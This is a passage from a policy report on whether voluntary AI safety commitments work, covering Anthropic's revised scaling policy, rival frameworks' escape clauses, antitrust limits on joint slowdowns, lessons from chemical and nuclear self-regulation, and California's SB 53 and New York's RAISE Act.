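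| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic starts from lower requirements and raises them if it leads or its rivals are careful |
| Security for much more dangerous models | A stricter standard, which Anthropic had still to define | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A full Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

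Under the old version, if Anthropic couldn't protect a dangerous model by other means, it would withdraw the model from use or even delete its weights, although it expected that this "should rarely be necessary". But a footnote contained the escape clause that SaferAI had pointed out, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic argued that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

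The 2023 version of that clause allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the two situations in which the company still promises to delay. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. "Highly capable" means that the model could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in a field that matters for international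 security.

Anthropic hasn't promised to delay if it is roughly tied with two other companies and one of them is careless, because neither situation applies. People worry about this case most, and it seems more likely than the other two. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

After readers complained that the text was unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This statement of intent is better than nothing, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

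### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some successes. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and kept them in version 3.0. It gives three reasons for changing the rest of the policy.

First, the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this ambiguous doesn't persuade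 them.

Anthropic also found that governments, especially the US government, were moving slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. And some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels may be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites RAND, a policy institute, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

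Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. According to Gallagher, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old system, because acknowledging those capabilities could force the company to stop. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise to pause can make a company's risk assessments less honest, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

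Critics mostly dispute whether Anthropic was entitled to back out. According to the critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse the change.

Williams and Freund also disliked the new version at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, and reporting high risk won't. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They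 thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it wouldn't pause alone, and they had never thought a pause was likely.

They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staff or money for its new safety goals, or board approval before it releases its most capable models. The new Risk Reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and Anthropic has to get outside review of them only in limited circumstances.

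Version 3.0 followed the policy's formal rules for revision. The policy had always let Anthropic change it with the board's approval, and the company published the new text and its reasons. Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels that would have required it to pause, so it released no model when a pause was due. But many people had understood the promise to be firmer, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

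The Seoul commitments make Anthropic's position more awkward because they include a pause commitment that it can't amend on its own. But they also let each company set its own thresholds and change its approach over time, so Anthropic can argue that it is still complying. If that argument is right, the pause commitment required very little of the companies that signed it.

### The other promises to pause

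OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower (Fortune, 2025). The April 2025 version has two capability thresholds. Models with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and models with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

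These conditions are better than none, particularly the promise to tell the public. But the third becomes easier to meet just when it matters, because once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the overall risk. The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI presents the clause as a response to a changing industry.

OpenAI also made a change unrelated to rivals. It moved persuasion, including the use of AI for political manipulation, out of the framework and into its usage rules and misuse investigations. Critics told Fortune that this made mandatory testing voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new framework's structure more sensible than before and praised its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified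 how sure it must be that its safeguards work. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the company would pause development or deployment if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Those alternatives already made the promise weak. In February 2025, DeepMind added the clause that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project objected to, under which its own measures might depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. DeepMind argued that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. This is true of stolen weights, since a thief can target the least secure company, but it is a weaker argument for releasing a dangerous model.

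Meta's 2025 framework would stop development of a model only if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's promise depended on its rivals from the start. Meta chose this standard because it wanted to judge its models by the danger they add to what already exists.

The four companies' cases differ more than the Future of Life Institute's reviewers suggested when they grouped them together and described the changes as a "moving goalpost". Anthropic gave up a promise that people had taken literally, whereas OpenAI kept its thresholds and added a way round them. Google and OpenAI both published their clauses about a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic wasn't the first to weaken its position in public. Anthropic's own footnote predated both clauses.

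### Slowing down together

By the time AI companies had weakened their promises to pause alone, their leaders were calling for everyone to slow down together. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved. Later in the first half of the year, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause.

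The Future of Life Institute points out that, under these offers, a pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Because the conditions may never be met, a company could continue indefinitely without breaking its promise.

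One company, OpenAI, did pause on its own. In August 2026 it said that it had stopped AI training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Fortune. So a leading company can survive a brief pause. But the old promises implied that companies would stop before any harm occurred and stay stopped until the safeguards were ready, which is much more than pausing for two weeks after an incident.

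The proposals became more concrete during the summer and autumn. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes several of them:

- In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body for testing advanced models, similar to the organisation through which the US financial industry regulates itself. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create one.
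- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for pacing frontier development. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access" and check whether they kept their safety commitments.
- Elon Musk wanted companies to test each other's models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies".

In almost every case so far, outsiders couldn't see what the company was doing, a problem Amodei's evaluators would address. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have counted the Superalignment team's chips, and one inside Google could have confirmed which model Deep Think was running on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the interest in outside testing but told Rubio-Licht that testers alone can't change a company's behaviour. She wanted common standards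 of measurement, a way to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix what the testers find, and warned that without these evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

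## Does the record show that voluntary commitments fail?

AI companies have tended to abandon or qualify their promises when keeping them might mean losing ground to rivals. That is a good reason to legally enforce the promises companies lose the most by keeping. It doesn't prove that laws would have worked better, because nobody seems to have compared laws with voluntary commitments for AI. Research on other industries suggests that self-regulation can work, but mostly when someone inspects the companies and they face consequences for cheating.

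### The advocates' argument

The argument for binding rules goes roughly like this:

1. Companies have kept their promises only in part.
2. Competition punishes a company that keeps an expensive promise when its rivals don't.
3. Companies judge for themselves whether they have kept their word.
4. Promises give governments an excuse to put off legislation.
5. Some companies oppose bills that would require what they have already promised.

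Therefore voluntary commitments won't control the risks of AI, and governments should make the important ones compulsory.

The claim about competition matters most. Partial compliance might improve with practice, and an outside auditor could take over the judging. But if keeping their word puts companies at a competitive disadvantage, the problem will get worse as the stakes rise.

### How partial is partial compliance?

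The evaluations support the first claim. Companies averaged 53% on the White House pledges, and twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published a safety framework. These figures may overstate the companies' performance, since vague promises are easy to satisfy. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, describes reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before release, as promised, but reportedly rushed the tests in a week. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

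The scorecards can't show how much of this companies would have done without the pledges.

### Competition as a game

Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that, under competition, "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." A simple game-theory model shows when this is true.

Suppose Northlake, the fictional company with the biology test, has one rival, Eastgate. Both have promised to hold back their next model for several months of safety testing. The table shows each company's expected profit for the year in billions of dollars, with Northlake's first. The numbers are invented.

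| | Eastgate keeps its promise | Eastgate breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Northlake keeps its promise** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Northlake breaks its promise** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If one of two companies releases early while the other waits, the early one takes most of the customers. If both release early, they share the market but lose money to accidents and public distrust, so each earns less than if both had waited.

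If Eastgate keeps its promise to wait, Northlake earns $8 billion by breaking its own promise and $6 billion by keeping it. If Eastgate breaks its promise, Northlake earns $3 billion by doing the same and $1 billion by waiting. Northlake therefore earns $2 billion more by breaking its promise, whatever Eastgate does. Eastgate faces the same choice, so both companies rush and earn $3 billion each, although both would have preferred to wait and earn $6 billion each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies may have been sincere when they made the promise.

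A penalty changes the outcome if its expected cost, the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company, is more than $2 billion. If the regulator catches half of all breaches, a $6 billion fine has an expected cost of $3 billion. Northlake would then earn $1 billion more by keeping its promise than by breaking it, whether Eastgate waits ($6 billion against $5 billion) or rushes ($1 billion against nothing).

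A small fine would do almost nothing to deter Northlake. The maximum penalty under California's Senate Bill 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. Northlake gains 2,000 times that by cheating. The power to block the release would work much better, since Northlake could no longer earn the 8.

A verified agreement can work without a fine. Suppose Eastgate and Northlake each agree to wait for as long as the other does, and both let in an inspector. If Eastgate secretly rushes, it earns $8 billion a year until the inspector tells Northlake, which then rushes too, and each earns $3 billion a year from then on. If the inspector takes three months to notice, Eastgate makes $4.25 billion over the year, less than the $6 billion it would have made by waiting. Cheating earns more than waiting over the year only if it stays hidden for more than about seven months.

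The agreement fails more easily than the penalty, though. If Northlake expects Eastgate to rush from the start, Northlake should rush too, with or without an inspector. The agreement also has to include every serious competitor, and it fails if a few months' lead is enough to win the market permanently.

### Does the game describe real companies?

The view that commercial pressure weakens voluntary commitments fits the promises to pause very well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wrote clauses into their frameworks that let them do less if their rivals did less. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, two outside writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors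 and chip suppliers behind expensive training runs wouldn't accept safety commitments that reduced their returns.

The game is much worse at explaining why companies neglect promises that are cheap to keep. Paying outsiders who report flaws costs a company like Apple almost nothing, and no rival could win the market by refusing to do it. Yet half of the White House signatories had no public evidence of such a programme for AI. Inattention seems more likely to be the cause than competition, and if so, a reminder from an evaluator might be enough to get companies to act.

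Competition can also reward good behaviour, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. In the game, a good reputation worth more than $2 billion would have the same effect as the penalty.

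Amodei isn't a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, and it may help explain why companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. It evidently wasn't strong enough to keep Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, even though Anthropic probably had more to gain from a reputation for caution than any of its rivals.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to keep the promise together, but in the United States this may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one.

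On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI development. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

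Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. In their complaint, they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public"; they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

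The plaintiffs object only to rivals deciding together to slow down. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they accept that any company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. A court might well find that a few approving posts on social media don't amount to an agreement. But the threat of triple damages gives company lawyers a reason to keep any real agreement vague, which makes it harder to verify.

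An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in government guidance. For example, companies could ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would object to a planned collaboration. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

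Another expert pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected that defence. A court could likewise reject an AI company's argument that a joint slowdown was justified on safety grounds.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That seems right for sharing test methods or accident reports, which doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. It is much less clear that a Justice Department letter could protect an agreement to delay new models, which is what Northlake and Eastgate need.

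Antitrust law therefore strengthens the advocates' case where it was already strongest, because companies don't have to agree with each other to wait if a statute orders every one of them to wait until its model passes a test. A national law wouldn't bind foreign competitors, though, which is why Fauchet wants a global agreement.

### Companies as their own judges

Few people dispute that companies judge their own compliance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would partly remedy this. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also commits Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals, which raises no antitrust problem because Anthropic would be acting alone.

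Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The game suggests he is partly right. An inspector who cannot punish can do little about a company that made a promise on its own and no longer thinks it worth keeping, but can still sustain an agreement between rivals by reporting quickly.

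An inspector also needs a standard. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher found much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because it requires so little. Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and no company writes the rules for its own audit.

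### Do promises delay laws?

The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The Biden administration described the voluntary pledges it obtained as a bridge to law. Three years later the Trump administration obtained another voluntary accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

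The promises may have delayed legislation, but the sequence of events is weak evidence that they did. Congress also failed for years to pass a national privacy law, and that failure is not usually blamed on voluntary pledges. Trump opposed AI regulation for his own reasons, including competition with China. Several states did pass laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. So the promises may have made weak laws easier to pass, and possibly strong ones harder.

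Some companies have opposed some bills that would require what they had already promised. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against AI laws, while Anthropic supported several state laws. Opposition doesn't prove that a promise was insincere, because a bill may also add liability or paperwork that the company never accepted. The strongest evidence of insincerity would be a company opposing a bill that required only what it had pledged.

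A company's support for a law doesn't prove that it is sincere either. By mid-2026 the three leading developers had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, but according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no existing law or proposal required a company's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The group campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

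### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can be secured faster than laws. Seven companies had signed the White House's pledges within months of GPT-4's release, too soon for any legislature to have finished a bill. Several people told Transformer that the pledges were a good first step because of this speed and because they let policymakers see a prototype of a rule before imposing it on everyone.

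One lesson from the prototypes was how soon quick tests of biological knowledge stop being useful. If Congress had written those tests into law in 2023, companies might still be running them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic feared that early legislation would create such pointless duties and miss the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws first, so that later rules could be based on evidence.

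Amodei now thinks that period is over. He wants the law to require independent tests of the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and to let the government block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. So the best-known corporate defender of starting with transparency no longer thinks transparency is enough. His argument justifies the early promises, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it implies that the company's position was right at each stage.

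Some voluntary practices later became legal duties. The California and New York laws on safety frameworks, for example, built on documents that companies were already publishing. Legislators could see that frameworks were practical, and companies could hardly claim otherwise. This is probably the voluntary system's greatest achievement, but it also meant that legislators inherited the companies' choices about what to include.

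Promises and public scoring have also produced disclosure, as the early gains on the transparency index showed, although those gains didn't last.

The strongest objection to replacing promises with law is that a bad law is hard to remove. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner that rigid rules could "smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood", and that a government which tightens its rules after every advance doesn't really have a policy. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be harder to regulate well than earlier new technologies, many of which governments regulated badly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a federal proposal that relied on tests for loss of control and a system of certified assessors, neither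 of which existed yet. If Congress overrode state laws before those tests and assessors existed, the public could end up less protected than before.

These are good arguments for careful drafting and for letting an agency update technical standards, but weaker ones against requiring a company to do what it has already promised, since the company presumably thought that was feasible.

Even sympathetic writers want more than voluntary promises. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, while noting that other questions remained unanswered. Two months earlier, in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), he had criticised reported plans to keep the White House's voluntary testing framework secret, warning that an unpublished framework wouldn't reassure anyone. The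 Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Both think tanks see a role for self-regulation but differ over how much government it needs.

### What happened in other industries

The best-known test of self-regulation comes from the chemical industry. After a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

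In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the programme's members with companies that hadn't joined, using emissions data from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996. They judged each factory against others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. The whole industry became cleaner, but members didn't improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Anyone looking only at members would have seen emissions fall and might have credited the programme.

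Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that the programme failed to reduce pollution. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in a companion study, they estimated that the programme cut accidents by more than two-thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, companies will take more care to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harms they wouldn't have to pay for.

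The American nuclear industry is the usual example of voluntary commitments succeeding. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives see how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with a large improvement in safety. Emergency shutdowns did become much rarer, but the federal regulator was also tightening its rules, and every American plant belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members to compare.

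The nuclear companies also had reasons not to cheat that AI companies lack. Most sold electricity in their own protected territories, so a careful company didn't lose customers to a careless one. Each also knew that one more serious accident could lead the government to close every plant. The regulator could also shut a plant that ignored the institute, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987.

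American stockbrokers are a closer match, because they do compete. Their self-regulatory body, FINRA, can investigate, fine and expel members, and a federal regulator oversees it. Most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion may put them out of the industry (Cato Institute, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed this model for AI. Cato worries that a similar body for AI could decide whether a company may sell its product at all, which is a lot of power for an organisation that is only partly public. But a body without that power would resemble Responsible Care.

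BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* also argues that self-regulation works best when it combines industry expertise with independent checks and legal oversight. The organisation runs such schemes, so it would benefit if AI companies adopted one, but the research mostly supports this view. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), for example, studied companies that had promised the US environmental regulator to police themselves, and found that they were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely.

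### The comparison nobody has made

To show that laws work better than promises, a researcher would have to measure how well companies follow a safety practice before and after a law requires it, and compare them with similar companies that have only promised to follow it. Researchers have done something like this in public health. Shauna Downs and colleagues (2013) reviewed policies on trans fats, which cause heart disease, and found that bans were the most effective way to remove them from food, while voluntary limits had mixed results.

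Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for AI. It would be difficult because state laws cover most of the handful of leading companies at once, leaving almost none to compare them with. A researcher could instead follow one company over time and check whether it does better on the duties that California made compulsory in 2026 than on promises that remained voluntary. But companies' frameworks and models changed over the same period, and nobody can measure a model's safety nearly as precisely as a laboratory can measure the trans fat in a biscuit.

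Published documents would be a poor substitute for that measurement. Anthropic's legally binding framework is thinner than its voluntary one, so counting all the safety measures on paper might suggest that the law had made things worse, while counting only those a court could enforce might suggest the opposite.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a 1986 federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI has no equivalent requirement yet. If every large developer had to report the same safety data in the same form, researchers could test whether companies that make voluntary commitments behave better than those that don't.

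## How did the pledges and their critics shape state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Many of these developers had already made similar promises, and California's statute mentions the voluntary frameworks. There is less evidence that the scorecards affected the laws. Several evaluators campaigned for the bills, and a few helped write the report that California's law drew on, but the official documents rarely mention any evaluator's scores.

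### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul commitments. Most of the scorecards didn't exist yet, so the push for a binding law can't have started with their findings. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and three sponsored this one: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, the youth organisation now called Encode.

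The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's main requirements in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a briefing for legislators on the bill that followed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill would also have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these requirements.

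Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power had cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a later one.

Much of the technology industry, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, Tong reported in Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. OpenAI was backing another bill at the time, which would have made companies label AI-generated content. Both bills addressed subjects in the White House pledges, but labelling content costs much less than holding back a model.

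Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. But he objected that the bill applied strict standards to anything a large model did, however basic, and did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and asked a group of experts to provide that evidence.

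### What survived in SB 53

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended that companies disclose more about risks and safeguards, that developers report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers and that independent outsiders evaluate models.

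Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which had until then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. More than 40 other groups supported it, including trade unions, Common Sense Media and three organisations that grade or track AI companies: the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and AI Lab Watch. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the committee's list of supporters.

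The bill became stricter in July 2025 and much weaker in September. The committee describes the September changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

| | Before the September changes | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
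| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing serious risks |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |

The last change matters because, under the final law, a thief could copy the weights of a leading model and the company might not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt. In the study of the White House pledges, companies scored worst on protecting model weights, partly because they published so little about it.

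The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed even the weaker version. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, so the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. Their argument about small companies is good, but the one about fines is weaker because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

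The official lists named OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) recommended that California avoid duplicating requirements set elsewhere, such as the European Union's code of practice, which it intended to sign. A year later, it said it had supported SB 53.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 requires far less. It still regulates by size, which Newsom had objected to, because it uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds one for revenue.

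### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The law applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which gives a large developer four main duties concerning its framework:

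1. **Publish it.** The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally.
2. **Follow it.** A company that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law.
3. **Explain changes.** The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
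4. **Tell the truth about it.** The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

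Suppose Northlake, the fictional company with the biology test, has revenue above the threshold and a framework that requires its filters to survive two weeks of attack before release. If it releases a model after only one week of testing, it has broken the law. If it also announces that it completed the two weeks, it has probably committed a second violation. But before the release, Northlake could legally shorten the required test to one week if it published its reasons within 30 days. It could also have promised only one week originally.

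The law makes a company keep its current promise but doesn't require that promise to be a good one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Anthropic could legally have dropped its promise to pause even if that promise had been in a binding framework, because it published the new text and its reasons.

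SB 53 is stricter about timing. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators by the day it deploys a new model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company might claim that exception for an "experimental" release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the claim would be hard to defend if anyone could use the model for ordinary work.

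The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state justice department expected enforcement to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it would need new funding to cover this. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before Wiener expanded SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and its supporters included Encode. The original version was stricter than California's law. According to the California committee's analyses, it included penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, protection for employees and contractors who report problems, and independent audits.

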